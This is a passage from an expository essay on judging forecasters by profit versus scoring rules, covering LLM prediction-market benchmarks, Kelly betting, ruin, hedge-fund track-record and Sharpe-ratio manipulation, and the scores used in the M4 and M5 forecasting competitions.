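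*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* shows that if everyone in a market is a Kelly bettor, the price is the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth. With $100 each and forecasts of 45% and 90%, A and B would set a price of 67.5 cents. B's wealth relative to A's doubles (0.9/0.45) after each event that happens and is divided by 5.5 (0.55/0.1) after each one that doesn't. If the true probability is 60%, A eventually owns nearly all the money, although it was B who made a profit at a fixed price of 50 cents.

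### Prophet Arena

Language models are convenient for testing these ideas because they can make thousands of forecasts, and researchers can record the market price at the time of each one. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, by Yang, Mahns and colleagues, describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tested 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. Every model received the same news and current market prices, and the researchers excluded forecasts made in the last three hours. To measure profit, they simulated a $1 bet in every market on whichever contract the model's forecast favoured, so a return below $1 is a loss.

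| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five models the paper highlights, but still lost almost 6 cents on the dollar. Its lead over the market is well within the margin of error (±0.006 on each score), so this is not clear evidence that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. The models could also see the market price, and a model that copied it would match the market's Brier score without having any edge. Claude Sonnet 4 forecast less accurately than Grok-4 but lost less money, although the uncertainty in its return (±$0.101) is more than twice the difference between the two models' returns.

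The betting rule probably contributed to the losses. A dollar buys twenty contracts at 5 cents but only about one at 95 cents, so small errors about unlikely events cost a lot. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found that Kalshi's prices are fairly accurate overall, but that low-priced contracts win less often than buyers need to break even, while high-priced ones win more often.

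### Testing the bet-sizing rules

Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt to compare ways of betting. They spread a fixed budget over Kalshi and Polymarket contracts and assumed that their orders would not move prices. Nicole Kagan, a co-author, works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi earns fees when people trade. This is a reason to look closely at the trading results, though readers can check the theorems themselves.

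The table shows some of the results for Brier-sized bets, as percentages of the money staked.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (prompt B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (prompt B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

Like forecaster B, GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market but made money because its disagreements were more often on the right side. Moving its forecasts towards the price would have kept most of its bets on the same side and could have improved its score. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the market about twice as much in total and earned nothing, as one would expect from random disagreement with a fair price.

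Five of the 18 entries had better Brier scores than the market. Brier-sized bets on their forecasts returned between 26% and 39%, while equal stakes would have returned only about 2% to 9%. This is good evidence that sizing matters. A fixed-budget rule loosely based on Kelly's formula would also have been profitable, returning 11% to 18% for the same five.

The full Kelly strategy lost the entire bankroll for many models, but the test was unfair because the formula in the paper's appendix is wrong for No bets. It divides the gap between the forecast and the price by 1 − q, where q is the Yes price, for both Yes and No bets, but the divisor for a No bet should be q. It also lets the trader borrow when the result is above 100%. If a Yes contract costs 90 cents and the forecast is 30%, the printed formula gives a stake of six times the trader's wealth, whereas the correct one gives two-thirds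 of it. Overconfident forecasts would also damage a bettor using the correct formula, as B's example shows, but more slowly.

A further experiment shows that a Brier score alone is a poor guide to profit. The researchers created four artificial forecasters with the same average Brier score on the same 27,516 markets. One stayed close to the market price, for instance, while another moved further from it. When all four were more accurate than the market, bets sized by the Brier score returned between 38% and 49%. When all four were less accurate by the same margin, those bets lost between 30% and 77%. Bets sized by the log score lost less for every forecaster in that second case, because they grow more slowly as the gap between forecast and price widens.

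### Do accurate forecasters really lose money?

Gu and colleagues say that forecasters whose probabilities beat the market's routinely fail to profit from them, and cite three studies. In one, Prophet Arena, the lead over the market was too small to be sure of, and the other two show something different.

The largest study, by Joshua Della Vedova, covers 222 million prediction-market trades. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. A contract's break-even hit rate is its price, so someone who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses money. Della Vedova reports that no type of trader was more accurate than the prices they paid implied. The study therefore shows that traders with a good hit rate can lose money,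 but not that traders with better probabilities than the market do.

The groups differed in when and how they traded. On average, the automated traders bought more than eight days before a contract was settled, and casual traders about three days before. By then, the price already reflected much of the information that made the casual traders right. Quantpedia attributes about 70% of the automated traders' advantage to timing and the rest to better prices, which came partly from posting offers and waiting for others to accept them. A Bloomberg analysis reprinted by The Edge Singapore gives a similar total profit of $131 million since the start of 2025, most of it earned by 823 accounts.

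In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, several language models were more accurate than the market price when the event was far off, but the price became more accurate as the event approached. An average over all forecasts can hide an edge that exists only early on.

In the third study, *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether the Bitcoin market would be rising, falling or flat the next day. Training made the predictions more accurate but lowered the trading returns, which they attribute to rewarding correct labels without regard to risk or the size of price moves. The trader who expected a rise and bet on a fall faced the same problem, which can't arise in the same way with a contract that pays a fixed $1.

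### Language models trading with real money

Gu and colleagues ran their Kalshi pilot for 26 days in April and May 2026. The Gemini 3 agent used Brier-sized bets and adjusted them every two hours. It started with $200 and finished with $360.67 after paying $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

In an earlier live trade in late March, the agent made $45.65 on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, and the price of Yes had dropped to 12 cents. The agent had also been betting on No until it worked out that the official figure would be measured at 7 a.m. on a Friday, before the first shipments could count. It switched sides, bought 81 Yes contracts and sold them the next day at 87 cents. This is a convincing example of finding a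 mispriced contract, but the researchers picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often an agent will find another. The pilot's results exclude a market on the month's top AI model, because that market's rules didn't say which ranking would decide it. The researchers present the pilot as a test of whether the strategy can survive real trading costs, and it did at this small scale.

In a larger trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Trading costs were probably part of the reason. The gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought at 50 cents and immediately sold at 48 would lose 4% of its stake. But trading costs don't explain the ranking, since Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest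 trades and lost the most.

The same models lost only 1.1% on average in four weeks on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets. They traded much less there, and one didn't trade at all, so their losses may have been smaller because less money was at risk. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets and lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

Zhang and colleagues designed the trial on the principle that profitable trading requires accurate prediction. Forecaster B is a counterexample, and the trial can't test the principle because it reports win rates, not scores for stated probabilities. An evaluator who recorded the forecast, the price and the size of every bet could see which of the score gap, the divergence and the trading costs had caused the losses. The models in the trial are also old now, and several newer models that Gu and colleagues tested had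 better Brier scores than the market.

Better trading rules can improve results even if the forecasts stay the same. In a replay of past markets, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and found that rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk helped, though the sample was modest. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which scores agents by Brier score, treats this dependence on trading rules as a weakness of profit as a measure. It argues that an agent can increase its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, whatever its forecasting skill. This can work over a short record, in which the rare large loss may not appear. But if a contract costs 99 cents and the event has a 99% chance, the expected profit is zero however large the bet.

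In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents of this kind to trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Recent results from other markets give little reason to expect such agents to find an edge unaided. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a later fleet from the same developers. Neither group showed any skill at predicting the direction of prices, and the later one lost money. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a test on shares, found no run with a statistically significant *alpha*, the return left after accounting for overall market movements, and a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. Shares and cryptocurrencies have payoffs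 that vary in size, so these failures don't show that the same models would do badly with $1 contracts.

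## Scoring by cumulative profit and loss when ruin is possible

Someone who buys a $1 contract can lose only what they paid for it. A trader who sells shares short, or borrows to buy them, can lose everything in one move, and then has no money left to act on later forecasts. Taleb builds this into his preferred measure. If g(x_t) is the payoff in period t, cumulative profit and loss is

P(T) = P(0) + Σ 1[S_(t−1) > b] · g(x_t), summed over periods 1 to T.

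Here S_(t−1) is the total of all payoffs before period t, and b is the *survival mark*. The factor 1[...] equals 1 when that total is above b and 0 otherwise. Without this factor, the formula gives ordinary P&L.

The trader who expects a rise but bets on a fall loses 1 point each week the market rises and gains 10 each week it falls. Suppose this trader has a reserve of 5 points, so b = −5, and trades for ten weeks.

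| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +10 | −1 | +10 | −1 | +10 |
| Total, no stopping | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | +5 | +4 | +14 | +13 | +23 |
| Total, stopping at −5 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The trader goes broke in week 5 and misses all three falls. If the first fall had come in week 1 and the five rises had each come a week later, both totals would have ended at +23. The order of events matters under a survival condition but doesn't affect a hit rate, a Brier score or ordinary P&L.

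Read literally, the formula wrongly lets a broke trader bet again. S_(t−1) includes payoffs the trader never received, so after week 6 it climbs back above −5, betting resumes, and the final total is +13. Taleb describes the mark b as an absorbing barrier, so the calculation should stop for good the first time the total reaches it.

The chance of ruin depends heavily on the reserve. Let r be the chance that the trader ever falls 1 point below the starting level. This happens at once if the market rises in the first week. If the market falls instead, the trader gains 10 points and must then lose 11, one at a time. So

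r = 0.7 + 0.3r¹¹,

which gives r = 0.707. The chance of losing a reserve of 5 points is r⁵, or 18%. With 10 points it is 3%, and with 20 points about 0.1%, although the forecasts are the same in each case.

### One bettor over time, many bettors at once

A bettor who reinvests has another problem, because each loss shrinks every later bet. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses the example of a fair coin toss that adds 50% to the bettor's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. On average, one toss multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%.

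After two tosses, a starting $1 becomes $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 or $0.36, each equally likely. The average is $1.10, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 0.9, so a bettor who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% a toss (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

| Tosses | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.63 | $0.59 | 38% |
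| 20 | $2.65 | $0.35 | 25% |
| 100 | $132 | $0.005 | 14% |

A few very lucky bettors keep the average high. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that individuals can use a group average to predict their own results over time only if the quantity averaged changes in the same way in every round. For a bettor who wins 50 cents or loses 40 on every toss, that quantity is the change in dollars, which averages +5 cents. For a bettor who reinvests, it is the change in the logarithm of wealth, which averages ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053. They propose ranking gambles by growth over time, and say this removes the need for a utility function, the formula economists use to convert money into subjective value.

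A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average annual return of +5%, but its investors have lost 10% of their money. Anyone reading a fund's record therefore needs the compound return when profits are reinvested.

The group average is still the right figure for someone who owns many independent bets. A firm with 100 traders, each tossing a separate coin, would grow by about 4.9% a toss if it pooled and redivided the money after every round.

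Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory already covers such cases. It ranks gambles by Σ p·U(x), where p is the probability of ending up with x and U(x) is the subjective value of that outcome, without any assumption about averages over time or groups. If U is the logarithm, the reinvested coin toss has an expected utility change of −0.053, so the theory ranks it below not betting.

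They also give a counterexample to ranking by growth. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Process B usually multiplies wealth by 10, but each round has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000 instead. More than 99.9% of the time, B ends with $10 million. Yet B's average growth is about −19 powers of ten per round, compared with −3 for A, so ranking by growth favours A, which virtually nobody would choose.

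Three rounds are too few for a long-run growth rate to be much of a guide, and logarithmic utility gives the same bad ranking. Expected utility avoids that ranking only with a different utility function, which somebody has to choose. Doctor and colleagues also make the more practical objection that people need money to live on along the way. An investor can finish with a good total and still have had a year when they could not pay the rent. But their reply does not make average wealth a good guide for a lone bettor.

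### What a profit reveals about the forecaster

Taleb says that P&L corresponds "tautologically" to the real world. That is right for the person whose money was at stake, since P&L records what they gained or lost. Judging from P&L whether to trust the forecaster next year is harder, because P&L depends on bet size, borrowing, costs and luck as well as on the forecasts.

The coin toss separates these influences, because every bettor in the next table knows the odds exactly.

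| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per toss |
|---|---|
| 25% | +0.6% |
| 50% | 0% |
| 100% | −5.1% |

Someone who borrows to stake 250% of their wealth loses everything on the first tail. A charge of 2.5% of each stake would cancel the growth of the bettor who stakes a quarter of their wealth.

Luck can also put the worst strategy at the top of a league table. Suppose ten people stake all their money on each of ten tosses, each with their own coin, while any number of others stake a quarter of theirs. Someone who stakes everything and gets seven heads turns $1 into $3.69. Someone who stakes a quarter ends with only $3.25 even after ten heads. There is an 85% chance that at least one of the ten who stake everything gets seven or more heads and finishes above everyone who stakes a quarter.

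*Measuring Managerial Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2013) makes a serious case for measuring skill in money. It uses the value a fund extracts from the market, and finds that the average fund generated about $2 million a year and that differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. A percentage return would miss some of this value, since beating the market by 1% on $1 billion earns ten times as much as beating it by 10% on $10 million. However, the evidence comes from mutual funds, which have much less freedom than hedge funds to use derivatives.

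When Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his strategies for hedging against disasters, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that a single track record can't support a general claim and that trading records can hide tail risks. They added that qualified investors could already see the results. They also asked why superforecasters, if they are so good, aren't rich. That question treats profit as a test of forecasting skill, so it is open to their own objection to relying on track records.

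Taleb also calls it meaningless to measure the static performance of someone who is certain to go bust eventually. But any constant yearly chance of ruin makes ruin certain eventually. At 10% a year, half of traders are ruined within seven years, while at 0.1% that takes about 690 years. A user with a ten-year horizon should care a lot about the first risk but little about the second.

### When a wrong probability helps

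Taleb also claims that miscalibration may be worthwhile if it lowers the chance of ruin. In his example, someone who mistakes a stone for a bear comes to less harm than someone who mistakes a bear for a stone.

In the coin toss, a bettor who knows the coin is fair and maximises expected money will stake everything and typically lose 5% a toss. A second bettor wrongly thinks tails has a 60% chance, calculates an expected return of 0.4 × 50% − 0.6 × 40% = −4%, and stays out. The second bettor does better despite having the worse probability, as Taleb says. But a third, who knows the odds and stakes a quarter of their money on each toss, does better than both. Likewise, a hiker who correctly gives a dark shape a 2% chance of being a bear should still walk around it, because the detour takes so little effort. In both examples, the wrong probability helps only because it offsets a bad decision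 rule.

Taleb's position is stronger when nobody knows the odds. Suppose bettors use the Kelly stake for whatever chance of heads they believe in. One who believes 60% stakes 70% of their wealth, which then shrinks by 1.4% a toss. One who believes 40% doesn't bet and breaks even. Compared with the best possible growth of 0.6% a toss, overestimating heads lowers growth by 2 percentage points, and underestimating it by the same amount lowers growth by 0.6. Bettors therefore do better to lean towards caution, but they can do so by staking less, without changing the stated probability. Leaving the probability unchanged matters when one person forecasts and another decides, because a forecaster who inflates a risk to protect a cautious client misleads everyone else who uses the number.

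### How to manufacture a track record

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can produce excellent returns. Its hypothetical manager, Oz, raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year US Treasury bills by 10 percentage points.

1. Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, and sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if it does.
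2. The fair price of a contract is 10% of $1 million, or $100,000. Oz keeps enough money in hand to pay every buyer, so the number sold, c, satisfies c = 100 + 0.1c. That gives about 111 contracts.
3. The fund's original money and the proceeds, $111.1 million in all, go into Treasury bills paying 4%.

In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. In the other one, it pays out about $111 million and has only the interest left, about $4.5 million.

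Ignoring interest, a fund with a 10% chance each year of losing everything must return about 11% in every other year for its investors to break even on average, since 0.9 × 1.111 = 1. The chance of five years without a loss is 0.9⁵ = 59%, and if the fund then closes, its investors will never discover the risk they took. Oz charges the customary 2% of assets plus 20% of profits above the benchmark, and can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees over those five years.

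The same trick can copy any pattern of good returns. To multiply a fund by X relative to its benchmark, the manager takes a series of fair bets that succeed with probability 1/X and otherwise lose everything. Foster and Young use this to calculate how often an imitator would go undetected.

| Yearly return above benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
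| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

The 10% row starts at 62%, not 59%, because imitating a 10% return takes only a 9.1% yearly chance of ruin. Daily reporting would not help, because the manager can split the yearly bet into daily ones without changing the chance of surviving the whole period.

Changing how managers are paid doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a manager must deposit a sum D and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can multiply money by X could have invested the deposit privately and gained D(X − 1), so will run the fund only if the fee F is larger than that. An imitator earns F with probability 1/X and loses D otherwise, so takes part if

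F/X > D(1 − 1/X).

Multiplying both sides by X gives F > D(X − 1), which is the skilled manager's condition. Any deposit large enough to deter imitators who care only about expected profit therefore deters skilled managers too. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the article that followed, concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two groups from their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or clawing them back will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

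These results show what a manager could do, but they don't show how many managers do it. Foster and Young cite research showing that many hedge funds have returns like those from selling insurance against a fall in share prices. They add that this doesn't prove intent, and a manager who has never heard of the trick may follow such a strategy in good faith.

### Gaming the Sharpe ratio

Investors often try to adjust for risk with the *Sharpe ratio*, a fund's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Oz's fund earns the same excess return in every year without a loss, so over a run of such years its standard deviation is zero and its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite, although its true ratio before fees is zero.

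The Sharpe ratio also penalises unusually good years. A fund that beats Treasury bills by 10 percentage points in each of nine years and by 60 in the tenth has an average excess return of 15 points, a standard deviation of 15 and a ratio of 1. If the manager had given away 40 of those 60 points, the average would fall to 11 and the standard deviation to 3, but the ratio would rise to about 3.7.

In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) tested how much this matters with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the coming year. Buying that half and selling the other half short would typically have gained about 64% a year on US shares between 1981 and 1999, and could never have lost money. Yet the strategy, spread equally across industries, had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26.

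They then worked out that a manager with no foresight can get the highest ratio by selling options at both extremes, giving up the largest gains and accepting huge losses in a crash in return for a steady income. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the best Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998, seems to have done something similar by selling insurance against a fall in US share indices. It told the Art Institute of Chicago that it could lose money only if the shares concerned dropped by more than 30%. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

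Even an honest manager may serve investors badly by pursuing a high Sharpe ratio. Using a theoretical model, *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) finds that managers who maximise the ratio over short periods reduce their investors' long-run performance. The loss is significant even when the investors' horizon is only a little longer than the manager's.

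### A measure that resists manipulation

Goetzmann and his three co-authors later proposed an alternative in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). As Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, sets it out, the formula is

Θ = ln[ (1/T) Σ ((1 + r_t)/(1 + r_f))^(1−γ) ] / ((1 − γ)Δt),

where r_t is the fund's return in period t, r_f is the risk-free return, T is the number of periods and Δt is the length of each in years. The number γ controls how heavily losses count. At γ = 3, a value that the fund-rating company Morningstar also uses, a year that halves the money relative to the risk-free asset contributes 4 to the sum, and a year that doubles it contributes only ¼. The result is the steady yearly return that would be worth as much as the fund's actual record to an investor with that attitude to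 risk. As γ approaches 1, Θ becomes the average logarithmic growth rate from the coin toss.

With γ = 3, and with points above Treasury bills treated as relative returns, the fund with one 60-point year scores 12.2%. If its manager gives away 40 points, it scores 10.3%, so the measure ranks the two versions correctly, which the Sharpe ratio did not.

The score plays much the same role for returns as a proper scoring rule does for probabilities. Under the conditions in the article, a manager with no special information can't expect to raise it by trading. A lucky record can still earn a high score, because the formula uses only returns that have occurred. Oz, for example, scores 10.5% after five clean years. A ten-year record with nine clean years and one crash would get a score equivalent to losing 87% of the money every year.

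The penalty for milder tail risks can be small. For a fund whose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 6%, Maillard's charge for bell-curve risk is γσ²/2, or 0.54% a month at γ = 3. If the returns are moderately lopsided towards large losses (a skewness of −1), the charge rises by only about 3%, to 0.56%. This penalty grows quickly with more volatile returns or a higher γ, so a reader worried about crashes should try several values of γ.

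### Dead accounts

Manufactured records look even better when failed funds are missing from the data, an effect called *survivorship bias*. Suppose 100 investors each put $1 into a different fund like Oz's, and a crash is a total loss. After five years, about 59 funds remain. Measured against Treasury bills, each has turned $1 into $1.69, so together they hold about $100, the amount the investors put in. But a database that listed only surviving funds would show an average gain of 69%.

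A single manager can create the same bias. Foster and Young point out that Oz can close the fund after a crash and open another the next year under a new name. Goetzmann and colleagues extend the idea to entire markets. If a type of investment disappears after its first disaster, its Sharpe ratio will look good whenever it can be measured. For the same reason, anyone judging AI trading agents needs the results of every agent the developer ran, including those it shut down.

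### Checking a P&L record

A reader who sees only a few years of profits can't distinguish Oz from a skilled manager. The table lists what else to ask for and what each request would reveal about Oz.

| Ask for | In Oz's fund |
|---|---|
| The positions held, as well as the returns | About 111 contracts sold, each owing $1 million if one event happens |
| The worst-case loss | About 96% of the investors' money in a single year |
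| Every account the manager has run, including closed and renamed ones | Any earlier fund that crashed |
| Returns per unit of risk, with the worst case counted | An infinite Sharpe ratio on the clean years, but a terrible Θ once a crash is included at its true frequency |
| Returns after all costs | 11.2% in a clean year, down from 15.5%, and on average less than Treasury bills |

A reader who wants to judge the forecasts alone also needs the size of every bet, to recalculate the profit with equal stakes. If the two totals differ greatly, much of the result came from bet sizing, which may reflect skill or one lucky large bet.

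The list of positions is the most useful of these items because the reader can work out the worst case from it without waiting for a crash. A manager may want to keep current trades private, since rivals could copy them. Disclosing positions several months late, or having an independent auditor calculate the largest possible loss, would protect the manager's ideas and would still have exposed Oz in the first year.

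## Scores used in forecasting competitions

Entrants in a forecasting competition usually hold no positions, so the organisers cannot rank them by profit and instead use a formula based on their errors. That formula is the entrants' payoff function, whether or not it resembles the payoff of anyone who might use the forecasts. The organisers of the M competitions have changed their formulas from one contest to the next, and each change favoured a different kind of forecast.

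### Name the target before choosing the score

Most competitions ask for a single figure, such as next month's sales. If a forecaster thinks sales are equally likely to be 10, 20 or 60 units, the best figure to submit depends on how the competition scores forecasts.

| Score | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 30, the mean |
| Absolute error | 20, the median |
| Absolute error divided by the outcome | 10 |
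| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 60 |

The third score, the ordinary percentage error, favours low forecasts. A forecast of 20 is 100% too high if sales are 10, but a forecast of 10 is 83% too low if sales are 60. For anything that can't be negative, the error of a forecast that is too low is never more than 100%.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how far this can distort a ranking. In a simulation of 100,000 days, three forecasters predict a volatile asset value. The statistician knows the true distribution each day and predicts its mean. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

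| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ outcome | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician is the only one of the first three forecasters who knows anything about the asset, but wins only on squared error. The huge numbers in the fourth column come from days when the asset's value was almost zero. Mr. Bayes knows what the statistician knows, but also knows which score will be used and changes the forecast to suit it. For the percentage error, that means forecasting practically zero every day.

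Gneiting concludes that an evaluator must either announce the score in advance or name the target, such as the mean or the median, and use a score that is *consistent* for it. A score is consistent for a target if stating that target gives the best expected score. This applies the idea of a proper scoring rule to single-figure forecasts. If a contest uses several scores with different targets, entrants should be able to submit a different forecast for each.

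In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used the percentage error. A shop that grades its sales forecasters by this measure encourages them to forecast low, and may then run out of stock.

### M4: typical values and ranges

The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series, from company sales to population figures. It graded each single-figure forecast with two scores. If f is the forecast and y the outcome, they are

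sMAPE = average of 2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

MASE = (average of |y − f|) / s.

Here s is the average size of the change from one past value to the next or, for seasonal data, from the same season a year earlier. It is the average error someone would have made in the past by using the earlier value as the forecast. A MASE of 0.8 means that the forecaster's errors were, on average, 80% as large as s.

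Because s is fixed before the forecasts begin, MASE rewards forecasting the median, as plain absolute error does. It suits a user who loses the same amount for each unit of error in either direction, such as a bakery that loses $1 on every unsold loaf and misses $1 of profit on every extra loaf it could have sold. Dividing by s makes series comparable, but it gives a product that earns $1,000 a year as much weight as one that earns $1 million.

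The sMAPE, or symmetric percentage error, divides the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of half the outcome and a forecast of twice the outcome both score 67%, so the sMAPE removes most of the bias towards low forecasts. For positive quantities, the best forecast f is a weighted median, in which each possible outcome y has weight y/(y + f)² in addition to its probability. The total weight of the outcomes above f equals the total weight of those below it. If the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, f is the ordinary median.

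The sMAPE can't exceed 200%, so it is hard to think of a business whose losses follow it. A forecast of 1 scores 199.6% if the outcome is 1,000 and almost exactly 200% if the outcome is a million. The score suits someone who cares about proportional error and considers a forecast that is out by a factor of 1,000 useless, however much damage it does.

Taleb's claim that M4's point scores follow the distribution of the quantity being forecast is true of MASE but not of sMAPE. Under MASE, an enormous outcome can produce an enormous error. The sMAPE is bounded, so, like the Brier score, it doesn't show how large a disaster was.

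M4 also asked for a range, from l to u, that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. Its *interval score* for one range is

[(u − l) + 40 × (distance by which y falls outside the range)] / s.

The multiplier of 40 is 2 divided by the 5% of outcomes that should fall outside the range. Without the division by s, a range from 60 to 100 scores 40 if the outcome is inside it and 40 + 40 × 3 = 160 if the outcome is 103. A range from 55 to 105 scores 50 in both cases.

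Raising the upper limit u by one unit adds 1 to the width and saves 40 whenever the outcome is above u, so the forecaster gains by raising u until the chance of exceeding it falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the 2.5% quantile. This score matches the costs of a power company that pays $1 for each unit of capacity it keeps ready for a swing in demand, up or down, and $40 for each unit by which a swing exceeds that capacity.

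### M5 and the cost of ordering stock

M5 used daily sales from the retailer Walmart. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) describes the competition's focus on products with intermittent sales, which go unsold on many days. Both of M4's point scores work badly for these products because the best forecast can be zero, and a shop that ordered accordingly would never have the product in stock. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60% of days and ten units on the other 40%. The median is zero, so zero is the best forecast under MASE. It is also the best under sMAPE if a forecast of zero counts as perfect on a day with no sales.

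M5 therefore used squared errors:

RMSSE = √[(average of (y − f)²) / (average of (past daily change)²)].

Squared error rewards forecasting the mean, which is four units a day in this example. The mean suits users who need totals, because the mean sales of each product in a shop add up to the shop's mean sales, while medians generally don't add up. Squared error fits payoffs where the harm grows with the square of the miss, so that a miss of 20 units does four times as much harm as a miss of 10.

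Taking the square root of the average squared error can change which forecast is best. With one forecast, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, so the best forecast is the median. Over the 28 days that M5 scored, the best forecast is close to the mean, but a little lower if sales are occasionally very high.

Squaring also makes the score more sensitive to extremes. If sales have a tail index of 3, their squares have a tail index of 1.5, so one extreme day can decide the result. For this reason, Taleb recommends absolute errors for fat-tailed quantities. But absolute errors reward forecasting the median, so an evaluator who needs the mean can't switch to them just because they are more stable.

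M5 weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, which brought the overall score closer to money. A parallel contest asked for nine quantiles of each day's sales, from 0.5% to 99.5%. It graded them with the *pinball loss*, which for a forecast q of the τ quantile is

τ(y − q) if y is at least q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q,

again divided by s to make series comparable.

The pinball loss is proportional to the cost a shopkeeper faces when ordering stock. Suppose a bakery loses $3 for every loaf it is short and $1 for every loaf left over. If it bakes q loaves and customers want y, it loses 3(y − q) dollars when y is higher than q and q − y dollars when y is lower. At τ = 0.75, the pinball loss in those two cases is 0.75(y − q) and 0.25(q − y). The bakery's loss is always four times the pinball loss, so ranking forecasters by pinball loss at the 75% quantile also ranks them by how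 much money the bakery would lose by following their forecasts.

The best number to bake follows from considering one more loaf. It saves $3 if somebody wants it and costs $1 if nobody does, so it is worth baking as long as

3 × P(y > q) > 1 × P(y ≤ q).

The two sides are equal when P(y ≤ q) = 3/4, so the right forecast is the 75% quantile. In general, τ is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two costs. As in the flood board example, there is an action threshold, which for each extra loaf is a 25% chance of selling it.

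If demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 loaves, the expected losses are as follows.

| Loaves baked | Loss from spare loaves | Loss from missing loaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (mean and median) | $5.00 | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| 90 (75% quantile) | $11.25 | $3.75 | $15.00 |
| 100 (maximum) | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |

A bakery that matches its output to the best possible forecast of mean demand loses a third more than necessary, as much as it would lose by baking enough for the busiest possible day.

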